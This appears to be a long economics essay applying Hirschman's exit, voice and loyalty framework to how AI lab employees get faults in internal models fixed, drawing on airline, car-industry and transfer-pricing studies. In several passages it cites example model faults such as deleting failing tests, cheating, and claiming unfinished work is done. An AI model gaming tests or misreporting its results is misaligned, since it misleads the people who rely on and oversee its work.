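Managers often can't tell which employees have other offers. Clark and colleagues show that this uncertainty can help employees who can't leave, because captive and mobile employees may both complain, and management has to treat them alike.

The payoffs above show how likely a departure has to be for management to do better by fixing the fault. Let *p* be the probability that the person complaining would leave if ignored. Fixing the fault gets management *K*. Ignoring her gets it 1 for certain, plus *K* if she is captive, which averages 1 + (1 − *p*)*K*. Fixing is better when *p* is more than 1/*K*. With *K* at 3, management should fix the fault if it thinks there's more than a one in three chance that she would leave.

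This is a good reason for captive employees to complain together with mobile ones. When 1,500 people at Amazon endorsed Claude Code in a forum thread, managers couldn't have known which of them were considering other job offers. It's also a reason for captive employees not to reveal that they can't leave, though this may be hard to hide for an engineer whose visa depends on her employer. A rule that bars everybody from rival models removes the uncertainty about user exit, so any threat left in a complaint must come from the chance that someone will resign or work less hard.

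Clark and colleagues also extend the game by letting management first decide whether to impose the change. If management needs an employee and knows she could leave, it doesn't impose the change, so she has nothing to complain about. If she can't leave, management imposes it and she keeps quiet. Both outcomes assume full information, and complaints appear only when someone has misjudged someone else. The record of complaints at AI companies may therefore understate the influence of their most sought-after researchers, because if a lab drops a planned change that it expects them to hate, they never need to complain.

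Clark and colleagues' main historical illustration is East Germany. Its citizens had been mostly quiet for decades, and observers thought the government was stable and didn't depend much on them. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out, and within months they were protesting in Leipzig and East Berlin. The government gave in and opened the Berlin Wall. Exit became easier before voice grew louder, the opposite of what the residual theory predicts. But the Soviet Union had also made it fairly clear that it would no longer use force to protect allied governments, which would have emboldened protesters even if the border had stayed shut.

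### Threats and information

The two sides disagree about whether a complaint has any force beyond the threat to leave. In the game it has none, because management already knows about the fault, having chosen the change that caused it, and knows how much the employee minds. It only needs to work out whether she'll leave.

Hirschman had a different situation in mind. Clark and colleagues point out that he thought of a decline in quality as an accident that managers would want to fix if they knew about it. In that case, a complaint can work by alerting them to the problem.

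The result depends heavily on how much management values the repair for its own reasons, such as not wanting to release a model that cheats. In Clark and colleagues' game, this value is in effect zero. If we call it *F* and add it to the game, management's payoff from fixing the fault becomes *K* + *F*, while its payoff from ignoring a captive employee is still 1 + *K*. Management then fixes the fault if *F* is more than 1, even though the employee was never going to leave. If *F* is 1.5, the engineer with no alternative gets 0.8 by complaining and 0 by keeping quiet, so she complains and management makes the repair.

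But managers would have fixed any fault with *F* above 1 that they already knew about, without waiting for her to complain. So a captive's complaint gets results by itself only if managers want the fault fixed and haven't noticed it, or haven't noticed how bad it is. At an AI company, this could easily be true of a model that has started deleting failing tests, but it is much less likely to be true of a trade-off that managers chose on purpose, such as a cheaper model or a ban on rival tools. Amazon's managers knew they were restricting Claude Code, so the engineers who objected could tell them only how unpopular the restriction was.

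Hirschman (1980), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an essay with the same title as his book, argues that voice matters most when producers don't really know how to supply what people want. His example is day care for small children, where demand grew before anybody had clear standards of quality, so providers needed the detail that complaints supply. AI companies often seem to be in a similar position when they train a model to behave well. There is no agreed specification of good behaviour in every situation, and the people who train a model regularly discover habits in it that they didn't intend.

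In the same essay, Hirschman suggests that people will complain more about some faults than others, whatever their chances of success. He had assumed in the book that complaining was always a burden. The protests that followed the American invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University in 1970 changed his mind, because many people plainly found taking part worthwhile in itself. He expected this to happen with matters of public interest, so customers would protest about a food that was a health hazard but just stop buying one that tasted worse. For such matters, *c* would be below zero in the game, and even a captive who expected managers to ignore her would speak up. Employees may therefore put up with a model's irritating tone but complain if it seems dangerous. Complaining for this reason doesn't make managers listen unless they also learn something from it.

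*Taking Voice Seriously*, an article in political science, goes further and argues that people without an exit can gain power because they are stuck. Clark and colleagues and an earlier game by the political scientist Scott Gehlbach both conclude that voice without exit has no force, and both assume that people who want to act together have already organised. The article objects that organising is the hard part, and that having no way out is one of the things that gets people to do it. In its example, a dictator considers making water five times as expensive. Nobody can stop buying water, so once a few people protest, many more have reason to join them. A sensible ruler would raise the price in stages and stop at the first signs of organised anger, so protest can inform the ruler well before it threatens the government.

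The article also points out that people organise more easily when they have dealt with each other for years, and that such ties form where few people leave. A company's engineers can organise more easily than its subscribers because they know each other and can find out in an afternoon whether others have noticed the same fault.

If both arguments are right, influence should be high when leaving is very easy, high again when it's impossible, and low in between. People in the middle have too little mobility to threaten anyone, but enough ways out to keep them from organising. Many arrangements at AI companies fall in that middle. A quota on Claude, or an exception for anyone who can make a business case, might reduce engineers' anger without giving them much leverage. The article bases this curve on reasoning rather than data, and ends by calling for experiments and observational studies.

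### What airline passengers do

The airline study by Gans and colleagues is one of the few attempts to measure how complaints vary with the ease of leaving. They collected about 3.9 million tweets to or about seven major US airlines between August 2012 and July 2014. Where a user's profile named a city with a major airport, they matched the tweet to the airline's performance in that city on that day. They measured performance by the number of flights that left more than 15 minutes late or didn't leave at all. They then compared airlines in the same city on the same day, so that a storm that delayed every airline wouldn't distort the result.

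When late and cancelled flights rose by one standard deviation, roughly their usual day-to-day variation, tweets rose by 0.078 standard deviations. The effect was small but consistent across a very large dataset. Tweets that mentioned delays rose about twice as much as other tweets, and very negative tweets rose far more than very positive ones.

The response was stronger where one airline dominated. For an airline with less than 15 percent of a city's flights, the same decline in punctuality was associated with 0.063 standard deviations more tweets. At 30 to 50 percent of flights the response was about 85 percent larger, and above 50 percent it was more than twice as large. In the appendix to the published version, Gans and colleagues used logarithms of the numbers instead and found a response only about 40 percent larger at 30 to 50 percent of flights, though it still doubled above 50 percent.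 They also cite an earlier study of American telephone companies, in which customers complained less to the regulator where there was more competition.

All this looks like good news for the idea that voice is a residual of exit, since people complained more where it was harder to avoid the airline. But Gans and colleagues explain it differently. In their model, a passenger who suffers bad service can complain at some cost to herself. The airline can then offer her a concession, and if it doesn't, she takes her future business elsewhere. The airline will pay for a concession only if it's worth less than the profit it expects from her later:

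δ / (1 − δ) × *m* ≥ *B* ≥ *C*

Here *m* is the airline's average profit from her per period after allowing for concessions, *B* is the concession, and *C* is the trouble of complaining, valued in dollars. The discount factor δ measures how much the airline cares about the future. If δ is 0.9, her future business is worth nine times *m*, so an airline that makes $20 from her per period would pay up to $180 to keep her. An airline that faces strong competition and makes only $1 would pay up to $9, so she won't complain if doing so is $10 worth of trouble.

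A dominant airline charges higher fares, so it has more to lose when a passenger leaves, and passengers therefore expect it to respond to complaints. This potential loss is Clark and colleagues' *K*, and the threat to leave is still essential. If there is only one airline, the model no longer applies, because a passenger who leaves has to come "crawling back". *Taking Voice Seriously* makes nearly the opposite prediction about people who can't leave. The airline data can't be used to test which prediction is right, because even airlines with more than half of a city's flights had competitors.

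The data on replies also favour the explanation based on customers' value. Airlines replied publicly to about 21 percent of tweets, and they were more likely to reply where they had a large share of flights or where the tweet mentioned something such as frequent flyer status. But a public reply can be little more than an apology. In *Exits, Tweets and Loyalty*, slides commenting on an early draft, Miller (2016) asked whether voice helps to discipline firms. In the study, complaints are the outcome to be explained, so it can't show whether airlines that received more of them became more punctual.

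The airline model applies only partly to employees. It supports the claim that people complain more when leaving is harder, at least while leaving remains possible. But an engineer's future value to the company comes from her work rather than from purchases. With her labour in place of fares, the model gives managers a reason to respond only if they think that ignoring her will make her work worse or lead her to resign.

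Gans and colleagues also found that passengers who got a reply to their first tweet were more likely to tweet at the same airline again, even after controlling for follower count and the tweet's subject. The replies may not have caused this, since airlines could have been choosing to answer people who were likely to write again anyway. But if replies do encourage people to keep complaining, a lab that keeps its engineers on its own model for their feedback will have to answer them, or they may stop giving feedback while still using the model.

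## Why would a company fix a fault that only its own staff suffer?

A complaint from someone who can't leave gets results mainly when managers don't know about the fault but would want it fixed. A lab has a reason to want its model fixed, because it pays the people whose time the model wastes. But the team that trains the model gets no money from its colleagues, so it loses none when they are unhappy and may feel little pressure to fix the fault.

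### Merging with a supplier

In his book, Hirschman assumed that customers lose nothing by leaving a supplier unless they are loyal. He corrected this in 1974, in the essay that also discussed day care. A firm that buys a specialised part often spends a lot of time and money teaching the supplier what it needs, and would have to do so again with a new one. The supplier also loses what it has invested if the customer leaves. Both therefore have a reason to settle disputes by talking. The economist Oliver Williamson had argued that the risk of these losses leads firms to merge with their suppliers (vertical integration).

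Hirschman thought a merger made talking between the two units routine rather than replacing it with orders. The units now share a goal and can readily complain to each other, and an executive above them can settle the disputes they can't settle themselves. He compared this to marriage, in which the couple takes such disputes to a psychotherapist.

A frontier lab fits this description fairly well. The engineers who use the model and the people who train it work for the same company, and its chief executive can tell the trainers what to fix. But Hirschman's argument is better at explaining why the two groups would talk than why the trainers would act on what they hear. It relies on the groups' common goal to make the trainers act, and in-house suppliers have sometimes ignored such goals.

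### Suppliers with a guaranteed customer

The usual worry about an internal monopoly is that head office funds it regardless of what its users think. Lowenstein (2025) retells Hirschman's example of public schools, which have the same two weaknesses as the Nigerian railways. The most influential families leave when quality falls, and the schools don't depend on profit. Preventing families from leaving would remove only the first weakness.

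General Motors had a similar problem with its parts divisions. In 1971 the Chevrolet Vega could not meet emissions standards, and GM's Rochester Products division refused to help. Chevrolet had to add an air pump to burn the exhaust gases more completely. An independent company, Holley, then designed a carburettor that made the pump unnecessary and saved Chevrolet $3 million a year. GM's management gave Rochester the contract to make it. Holley kept a small part of the business only after John DeLorean, who ran Chevrolet, protested strenuously. *Strategy and Irreversibility in Supplier Relations* (Helper, 1991) takes the story from a book based on DeLorean's recollections, and Rochester's managers might have given a different account.

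GM had everything in Hirschman's description, including a head office that could settle the dispute, but head office sided with the division that hadn't helped. Helper concludes that a company can't rely on orders alone to make its units adapt, and that haggling may be worse with a powerful in-house supplier than with an outside one. *The Contractual Governance of Transactions within Firms* similarly argues that top managers can't make every decision, and that theories that emphasise their authority often understate the cost of resolving conflicts between units.

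A lab's training team has a better reason to care about quality than Rochester did, because outsiders also pay for the lab's product. Many faults annoy both employees and customers, so one repair helps both. When customers never encounter a fault, employees have to rely on the company's internal motives to get it fixed. Such a fault may be in an unreleased model, a version trained on the company's own code, or very long tasks that few customers attempt.

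### Charging colleagues

A company can try to give its staff something like a customer's influence by making one unit pay another an internal price, called a transfer price. The economist Jack Hirshleifer published the standard analysis in 1956. As Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing* summarises it, the company does best if the buying unit pays the market price or, failing that, the supplying unit's cost of producing one more item (the marginal cost).

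Suppose a task costs a lab $2 in computing, and an outside customer would pay $5 for it. If the research department also has to pay $5, it will skip a task that is worth $4 to it, and the company loses $2 of value. Charging the department $2 avoids this as long as the lab has computing to spare. If the lab has none to spare, every internal task displaces a customer's task, and $5 is the right price.

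These prices are meant to get staff to use the model the right amount, but they don't necessarily give the supplier a reason to improve it. If the training division charges $2 for a task that costs it $2, it gains nothing when a colleague is satisfied enough to come back.

Marginal cost is also hard to apply. Baldenius points out that a company's head office typically doesn't know the marginal cost of each product, so companies usually let their units negotiate a price, or base it on recorded costs or market prices. A lab can measure marginal cost more easily than a factory can, because it can meter the computing each task uses. But the meter covers only the cost of running the model, and the time an engineer spends checking its output may cost far more.

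### Letting units buy elsewhere

A transfer price puts more pressure on the supplier if the buyer can take the money elsewhere. *Profit Centers, Single-Source Suppliers, and Transaction Costs* (Walker and Poppo, 1991) studies a large American manufacturer that had recently allowed this. Its assembly division, with revenues of over $2 billion, got more than half its parts from other divisions, and until a few years earlier it had been almost obliged to buy from them. Then management noticed that competitors were making equally good products more cheaply, and let the assembly division force the in-house suppliers to compete with outsiders. The business scholar Robert Eccles called this kind of policy exchange autonomy.

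The new policy made relations between the divisions more adversarial. But Walker and Poppo found that the assembly division and an in-house supplier could agree more easily on who would pay for design changes and more expensive materials when more outside companies could make the same part. Competition had no such effect with the division's outside suppliers, which had long-term, exclusive arrangements and less fear of losing the business.

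They also found less conflict with in-house suppliers whose equipment and skills were more specialised. Central engineers often helped the divisions solve their problems, a service that outside suppliers didn't get. This supports Hirschman's idea that somebody above the two units can help. A model trained on a lab's private code is a specialised product, so a lab may handle disputes about it better than an outside supplier would. However, the study covers only one company, and easier agreement about costs doesn't show that the parts improved.

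Other research on letting units trade freely is mixed. Eccles and the sociologist Harrison White described divisions that preferred outside suppliers because in-house ones were harder to manage. *Influence Activities and Strategic Coordination* found that managers judged on their own division's profits haggled more over price changes inside the company than in comparable dealings outside it. But the paper also argues that a company can carry out a common strategy better among its own divisions.

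*Transfer Pricing and Organizational Form* (Holmström and Tirole, 1991) belongs to a line of work arguing that integration can be efficient because it removes market incentives. Suppose a lab paid its training team according to how many engineers chose the lab's own model over a rival's. The team might make the model more pleasant to use and neglect slower work, such as training it to report when it has failed. A lab that wants the slower work done may be better off without an internal market.

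Letting a lab's employees use a rival's model isn't enough to create such a market, because the training team loses no money when a colleague switches. When computing capacity is short, the switch even frees some of it for paying customers. Pressure on the training team has to come from managers who notice the switch and mind it, perhaps because they see the bill for the rival's model.

### Car makers and their suppliers

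Car makers have tried both exit and voice with the companies that supply their parts. Helper and Sako (1995), in *Supplier Relations in Japan and the United States*, define an exit relationship as one in which a car maker that has a problem with a supplier finds a new one. In a voice relationship, it works with the existing supplier to solve the problem. They argue that voice requires a commitment that makes leaving difficult, such as a long contract or ownership of the supplier. The supplier has to share details of how it works and invest in changes, which it won't want to do for a customer that may soon leave.

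In 1993 they surveyed suppliers about their most important customer, and received 675 replies in the United States and 472 in Japan. They counted a relationship as voice if it met three conditions:

- The supplier gave the car maker a detailed breakdown of its production steps.
- It thought they would very probably still be trading in more than three years.
- It expected the car maker to help it match a competitor's lower price.

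Only 29 percent of the American suppliers and 32 percent of the Japanese ones qualified as having voice relationships. American suppliers with these relationships received 28 percent more awards from car makers, for things like quality and punctual delivery, and Japanese ones received 18 percent more. The Japanese voice suppliers also cut their costs by 1.5 percent a year more than other suppliers did, but the American ones did no better than the rest.

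This doesn't prove that voice improved the parts. Car makers decide who gets the awards, and they may commit themselves to suppliers that are already good. Helper and Henderson (2014) help with the second problem by reporting how the same suppliers performed for different customers. Among American suppliers that sold to both Toyota and US car makers, the average supplier cut defects by 50 percent for Toyota between 1990 and 1996, but by only 26 percent for its largest US customer. The suppliers' general competence can't explain that difference, but Toyota's way of working with them probably explains much of it.

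But Toyota could eventually stop buying from these suppliers. Among Japanese suppliers, 13 percent expected their customer both to help them match a lower price and to switch when the contract ended, compared with 6 percent of American ones. Helper and Sako say car makers were using the possibility of exit to make voice effective. One supplier's manager told them that "voice is not a cozy relationship". The car industry is therefore good evidence that a customer shouldn't leave at the first problem, but much weaker evidence about a customer who can never leave. A lab's employees can share as much detail with the trainers as Toyota did with its suppliers, but they have no contract that they could decline to renew.

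### A cost that no account records

When a company's staff have to use a poor model, its own research slows down. The company bears all of this loss, unlike harms that fall on outsiders, so a well-informed manager would have a strong reason to reduce it.

Consider an invented lab with 5,000 employees. Its new model often says it has finished work that it hasn't, and checking costs each employee 20 minutes a day. If an hour of an employee's time costs the company $200, the loss over 250 working days is:

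5,000 × 1/3 hour × $200 × 250 ≈ $83 million

Suppose the lab also has $10 billion in annual revenue, and a different fault adds two percentage points to its annual churn. If the customers who leave spend the average amount and the lab loses a full year's revenue from them, it loses $200 million. On these numbers, the fault that customers suffer costs more than twice as much as the one that staff suffer, but changing a single number can reverse which fault costs more.

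| What changes | Annual cost of the staff's fault | Annual cost of the customers' fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $83 million | $200 million |
| Employees lose an hour a day | $250 million | $200 million |
| The lab has 15,000 employees | $250 million | $200 million |
| Annual revenue is $2 billion | $83 million | $40 million |
| The extra churn is half a percentage point | $83 million | $50 million |

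With the other numbers as they were, the two costs are equal when employees lose 48 minutes a day.

Which fault costs more depends on revenue per employee rather than company size, because a bigger lab usually has more of both employees and revenue. The staff's fault costs about $16,700 a year for each employee, and two points of churn cost the same when revenue is about $830,000 per employee. Below that level, the staff's fault costs more. The invented lab takes in $2 million per employee, so the customers' fault costs it more. If a lab's revenue grows faster than its staff, the financial case for putting employees' faults first gets weaker.

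The comparison probably overstates the company's loss when customers leave, because the company also saves the cost of the computing they used. If serving those customers cost half of what they paid, the company loses only $100 million in profit.

The $200 an hour may also be too low, since a company hires researchers expecting their work to be worth more than they cost. Twenty minutes is about 4 percent of an eight-hour day. If research depended only on staff time, a year's work would take about ten extra working days. For a new model that would bring in $5 billion a year, that delay would cost roughly $200 million. This figure values the same lost time as the $83 million, so the two shouldn't be added together. It would also be too high if researchers spend much of their time waiting for computing power anyway.

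But the company can lose more than a year's revenue from customers who leave, because some will stay away for years after it fixes the fault, whereas employees stop losing their 20 minutes straight away.

### Why the smaller loss may get fixed first

In the table's last row, the fault that affects staff costs $83 million and the one that affects customers costs $50 million, but the company may still fix the customer one first. The $50 million appears as a shortfall in revenue, and somebody responsible for keeping customers has to explain it. The $83 million doesn't appear anywhere, because the company pays the same salaries whether its researchers spend those 20 minutes on research or on checking the model's work. Each researcher loses about $67 of time a day, which hardly seems worth raising with an executive.

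*The Visible Hand, The Invisible Hand and Efficiency* (Goldman and Gorton, 2000) says that when a firm forms, a market closes and managers allocate resources that were previously allocated by prices. If a fault in the lab's model cost an outside company 20 minutes per employee per day, the company could ask for a discount, and the negotiation would put a price on the fault. Inside the lab there is no such negotiation, so the fault has no price unless someone calculates one.

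Bonuses can make this worse. *Inside Organizations* (Gibbons, 2009) sets out a simple model of why companies get what they pay for. Let *a*₁ be the training team's effort on faults that drive customers away, and *a*₂ its effort on faults that slow the staff down. Suppose both are equally valuable, so the value to the company is *a*₁ + *a*₂, and the effort costs the team (*a*₁² + *a*₂²)/2. The company measures only customer retention, which depends on *a*₁, and pays a bonus of *b* for each unit of it.

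The team then sets *a*₁ equal to *b* and *a*₂ equal to zero. The company does best by setting *b* at 1, which produces a value of 1 at a cost of 1/2, for a net gain of 1/2. If the company could measure and reward both kinds of effort, the team would set both at 1, and the net gain would be 1. The company therefore gets half of what it could have had, even though the team responded sensibly to its bonus. A bigger bonus wouldn't help, because it would only produce more work on retention.

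The loss is largest for faults that only staff encounter, and smaller for faults that also bother customers, because work on retention then helps both groups.

Helper and Henderson suggest that something like this may have hurt General Motors, whose share of the US market fell from 46 to 20 percent between 1980 and 2009. They list GM's faith in basing decisions largely on well-defined financial criteria as one of several possible reasons it struggled to build good relations with suppliers and workers. GM also made cars that many people didn't want.

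### When the trainers are colleagues

At a lab, though, the people who train the model often work close to the researchers who use it, so they can hear that it's wasting everybody's time without needing a price signal.

The employees who train the model may not even need a complaint before they fix a fault. Suppose 100 of the invented lab's 5,000 employees train the model and, like everybody else, each loses 20 minutes a day to the fault, or about 33 hours a day in total. A repair that takes them 400 hours would save them that much time in 12 working days. Rochester's engineers had no such incentive, because Chevrolet had to deal with the Vega's emissions.

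This works best for faults in the kind of work the trainers do themselves, such as coding. They may never see how badly the model reviews contracts or designs chips. They also have less incentive to fix a fault if they can use a rival's model instead.

For faults that don't affect the trainers, a lab can rely on informal promises. The trainers might agree to fix serious faults if their colleagues send careful reports. Gibbons gives a condition for when an employer will keep a promise to pay a bonus that no court could enforce, and the same reasoning applies here. Breaking the promise saves the trainers some work now, but their colleagues stop sending reports. Suppose the arrangement saves the trainers a net 10 hours a month, and they discount the future at 5 percent a month. Its future value is 10/0.05, or 200 hours, so they would do a 150-hour repair to preserve it but not a 400-hour one.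 If they expect to change teams soon, they'll care less about future reports and will only do smaller repairs.

The harder problem for a lab without prices is deciding what to fix first. A complaint can describe a fault well without showing what it costs the company, and the trainers probably get more complaints than they can handle. Gibbons argues that where a company can't put a price on important actions, people lobby whoever has power over those actions. A senior researcher who sits near the trainers may get a small annoyance fixed before 300 people in another building get help with a fault that wastes half an hour of their day.

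Lobbying also makes complaints less accurate. Gibbons describes a model, based on work by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in which employees exaggerate even though their manager knows they do and allows for it. If the manager assumes that everyone doubles their lost time and therefore halves every estimate, an engineer who honestly reports 20 minutes gets credit for only 10.

A lab could avoid much of this by asking 50 randomly chosen employees to record for a week how much time they lose because of the model. Even if each spent an hour on it, the survey would cost $10,000 at $200 an hour, far less than the $83 million loss it could find.

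## Does commitment to the company's mission make employees speak up or stay silent?

A survey of time lost to a lab's own model works only if employees admit that the model wastes their time. An employee who joined the lab because she believes in its mission might be the first to report a fault, since she wants the project to succeed, or she might make excuses for the model. Hirschman thought loyalty could have either effect, depending largely on what a person gave up to join and what she would lose by leaving.

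### How loyalty can help

Hirschman argues in the seventh chapter of his book that loyalty keeps people in an organisation long enough to complain. When an organisation gets steadily worse, a member with no attachment to it leaves as soon as she'd be better off elsewhere. A loyal member stays past that point, grows unhappier and complains more. If that fails, she threatens to leave, and if things keep getting worse, she eventually does. The organisation benefits from her complaints during the extra time she stays.

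Staying can be rational. Hirschman argued that loyal people usually expect somebody, perhaps themselves, to put things right. So people who think they have some influence are more likely to be loyal, and loyal people look harder for ways to gain influence.

Hirschman also thought that loyalty does the most good when an organisation has a close rival, even though that is when it seems to make the least sense. If two clubs are similar, a slight decline in one could drive its members to the other before anyone had time to fix the problem. A country needs loyalty less because emigrating is already hard. Frontier labs are more like the clubs for their best-known researchers, who can easily move to a rival.

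A loyal member's threat to leave is also stronger evidence of a serious problem, because managers know she would rather stay. But loyalty makes leaving more painful, which makes the threat harder to believe. The game by Clark and colleagues can show how these two effects balance. In it, one engineer whom management valued highly left without complaining, because she had an outside offer worth 0.9 and a successful complaint would have got her only 0.8. If attachment to her lab reduced the value of leaving by 0.3, to 0.6, she would do better by complaining first, and management would give in because it knew she would otherwise leave. If attachment reduced that value by 1, she would stay whatever happened, so management could safely ignore her and she would keep quiet. With these numbers, she complains successfully if her attachment is worth between 0.1 and 0.9, and stays without complaining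 if it is stronger.

### How loyalty can hide a fault

Hirschman also described a kind of loyalty that people don't recognise in themselves. If joining was expensive or painful, members are slow to admit that they have joined something bad.

He drew on *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), a study by the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills. They recruited 63 college women for a discussion group about the psychology of sex. Some first had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to the experimenter, others read milder words, and the rest read nothing. All then listened to the same recording of a deliberately dull discussion. The women who had read the obscene material rated the discussion about a fifth higher than the others did.

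Hirschman accepted that such people would start complaining later than others. But he suspected they would complain harder once they could no longer deny the problem, because they would want to end up with something worth what they had put into it.

Hirschman was gloomier about organisations that punish people for leaving, as some churches, gangs and political parties do. The punishment deters members from leaving and from threatening to leave, so it can suppress voice too.

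Some recruits make sacrifices to join AI companies, though the companies don't put them through anything like Aronson and Mills's test. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls a recruiter asking him in 2022 whether he would pledge to donate two-thirds of his equity, as all the co-founders had. He couldn't quite tell whether the job depended on his answer, and he said yes. Someone who has pledged that much to a mission has good reason to hope it is sound.

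Employees' shares also make leaving expensive, because companies usually hand them over in stages and an employee who resigns loses the ones still to come. Say an engineer owns $2 million of stock in a lab worth $1 trillion, and would forfeit another $1 million by resigning. A fault that takes $1 billion off the company's value costs her $2,000. As an owner she wants the fault fixed, but resigning over it would cost her 500 times as much. If the company is public, she also has a reason to complain privately, where investors won't hear.

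Employees have put time into the model as well. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that individual employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. Someone who has rebuilt her job around agents suffers more than most people when a new model is worse, so she has more reason to complain. She may also be slower to conclude that she has relied on the agents too much.

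### Loyalty to a mission and loyalty to a company

Loyalty to a mission can set employees against their managers. *Extending Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Taggart and Bedwell, 2023) examines four US agencies that manage public land, including the National Park Service. These agencies attract people who care about conservation. Between 2018 and 2020, the federal administration pursued policies that many staff thought were bad for the land, and some employees aired grievances through anonymous Twitter accounts.

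Taggart and Bedwell interviewed 12 employees, who between them described people who resigned, asked for a different project, did the bare minimum, thwarted a policy or worked harder than their jobs required. The more senior interviewees described more ways to dissent. The study can't show how common any of this was, because the sample was small and many interviewees took part because the topic appealed to them. But it shows that people can be devoted to an agency's mission and still resist its leaders.

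Anthropic recruited in a similar way, drawing most of its early employees from the AI safety community, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). A leader there who says that AI might kill everybody is therefore repeating something close to the company's founding belief. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance above 10 percent within a decade when he backed Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that Hubinger had been giving such warnings for years. Even the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

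Samuel Marks, the other colleague who backed Coxon, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan reports. This counts against the idea that the people with most invested in AI companies deny that anything is wrong. But Marks was writing about the danger of AI in general. Employees could be frank about that and still be lenient about the current model's everyday faults, which the mission doesn't particularly encourage them to discuss.

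Some employees don't share the mission. Vendrov remembers a lunch in 2022 when someone said they were all there because they worried about existential risk. A teammate replied that some of them just wanted to build cool things, and there was an awkward pause. Anthropic had about 40 people in its office then and has more than 5,000 employees now. Former employees told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

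### Why people keep quiet

Researchers often find that employees stay silent because they expect to suffer for speaking up or expect it to change nothing. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 34 said they had at some point felt unable to raise a concern with their bosses. The most common reason they gave was fear that others would see them negatively, which could damage relationships they valued. Some also thought speaking up would make no difference.

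How managers respond can affect whether employees speak up. *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (James Detert and Ethan Burris, 2007) draws on surveys of 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain. Employees spoke up more when they thought their manager was open to suggestions, apparently because they felt safer. The link was strongest among the best performers. Since these are survey data, part of the link might arise because managers behave more openly towards people who bring them useful ideas.

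Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs after speaking publicly, which should reassure their colleagues somewhat. But both are team leaders, and a junior engineer might reasonably doubt that she'd get the same treatment. In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic spoke anonymously to Axios. Wright (2026), summarising the interviews in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, reports that employees feared the companies' unreleased models were becoming too powerful ever to release safely. They had also begun to suspect that their leaders were too intent on winning the race to care. That suspicion sounds like a belief that speaking up is futile. The anonymity may reflect fear, though confidentiality agreements could also explain it.

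Within weeks of joining Anthropic, Vendrov doubted that its alignment research would work on more powerful models. He thought the leadership was "very responsive to criticism", but he kept his doubts to himself because his colleagues were brilliant and he distrusted his own liking for grand theories. He later told himself that he needed a stronger case, because he kept losing debates.

A company that argues well can silence employees without threatening them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, leads the staff by writing essays and long memos and giving talks twice a month, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). This gives employees many arguments to dispute, but someone who has only a bad feeling about the model may think that isn't enough to raise in such a debate.

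Vendrov had that sort of feeling about the model's character. He lay awake one night over a tweet in which someone asked why Anthropic and OpenAI had both given their assistants the personality of "a traumatized bureaucrat". He thought it was because corporate customers and governments wanted one. In his journal he wrote that he didn't know why this was bad, only that it was. Then he messaged the tweet's author, whom he had never met, and over the phone shared a complaint that might have been useful to the people training the model.

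Vendrov's account is a junior employee's memory of a few months, recalled more than three years later, and he warns that he has given most space to the emotional moments. But people often notice that something is off about a model's manner well before they can say what. Vendrov could report only his dislike, without evidence such as the log of a failing test.

### Do employees see AI differently from the public?

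If mission and money kept employees from seeing a model's weaknesses, they should rate it more highly than outsiders do. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared Anthropic's staff with the US public. They asked 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults mostly the same questions in August 2026, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

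| Answer | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of my working hours that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% among workers | 75% |
| A task takes me a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

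The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. This is evidence that loyalty does not blind employees, because if it did, they would presumably overrate the current model as well as future ones. But an employee can correctly judge that Claude can fix a bug and still be too forgiving when it deletes the test instead. The survey also reached only about a quarter as many people as Anthropic now employs, and those who chose to answer their employer's questions may have been more enthusiastic than the rest.

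The gap in expectations for 2030 could make employees either more or less patient with faults today, so it doesn't show that they put up with more of them. An engineer who expects a much better model in a few months may not bother to report this one's faults. She would share the loyal member's hope that somebody will put things right, but would make no effort to bring that about. But an engineer who expects AI to be able to do most of her work within four years should be more worried than most people by a model that lies about its results.

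The answers about time savings may matter more for tolerance, because they describe the present. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand and 15 minutes with AI. If the model makes so many false claims that checking them takes 20 minutes, the engineer still saves 25 minutes and will probably keep using it. If AI only cuts the job to 45 minutes, the same checking makes it slower than working by hand. Anthropic's staff may stick with a faulty model simply because it saves them a lot of time, but they'd still have a reason to complain about the 20 minutes spent checking.

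Employees may also be optimistic for reasons other than loyalty to their lab. Stanford HAI (2026) reports a similar gap between AI experts and the US public. 73 percent of the experts and 23 percent of the public were positive about AI's effect on jobs. The experts forecast that generative AI would assist 80 percent of US working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10 percent. People who work closely with AI probably expect more from it wherever they work. Sacher and colleagues found that in both of their groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment. The two groups therefore seem to reason in much the same way from different experience.

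Optimism doesn't stop people from being critical either. Pew Research Center (2025) found that experts were far more positive than the public about AI's potential, but both groups wanted more personal control over AI and worried that government oversight would be too lax.

### Leverage from the labour market

An engineer who can't switch models may still be able to switch employers, which is easy at the top of the profession. Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within a month in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, a start-up she co-founded, and was reportedly returning to OpenAI within days.

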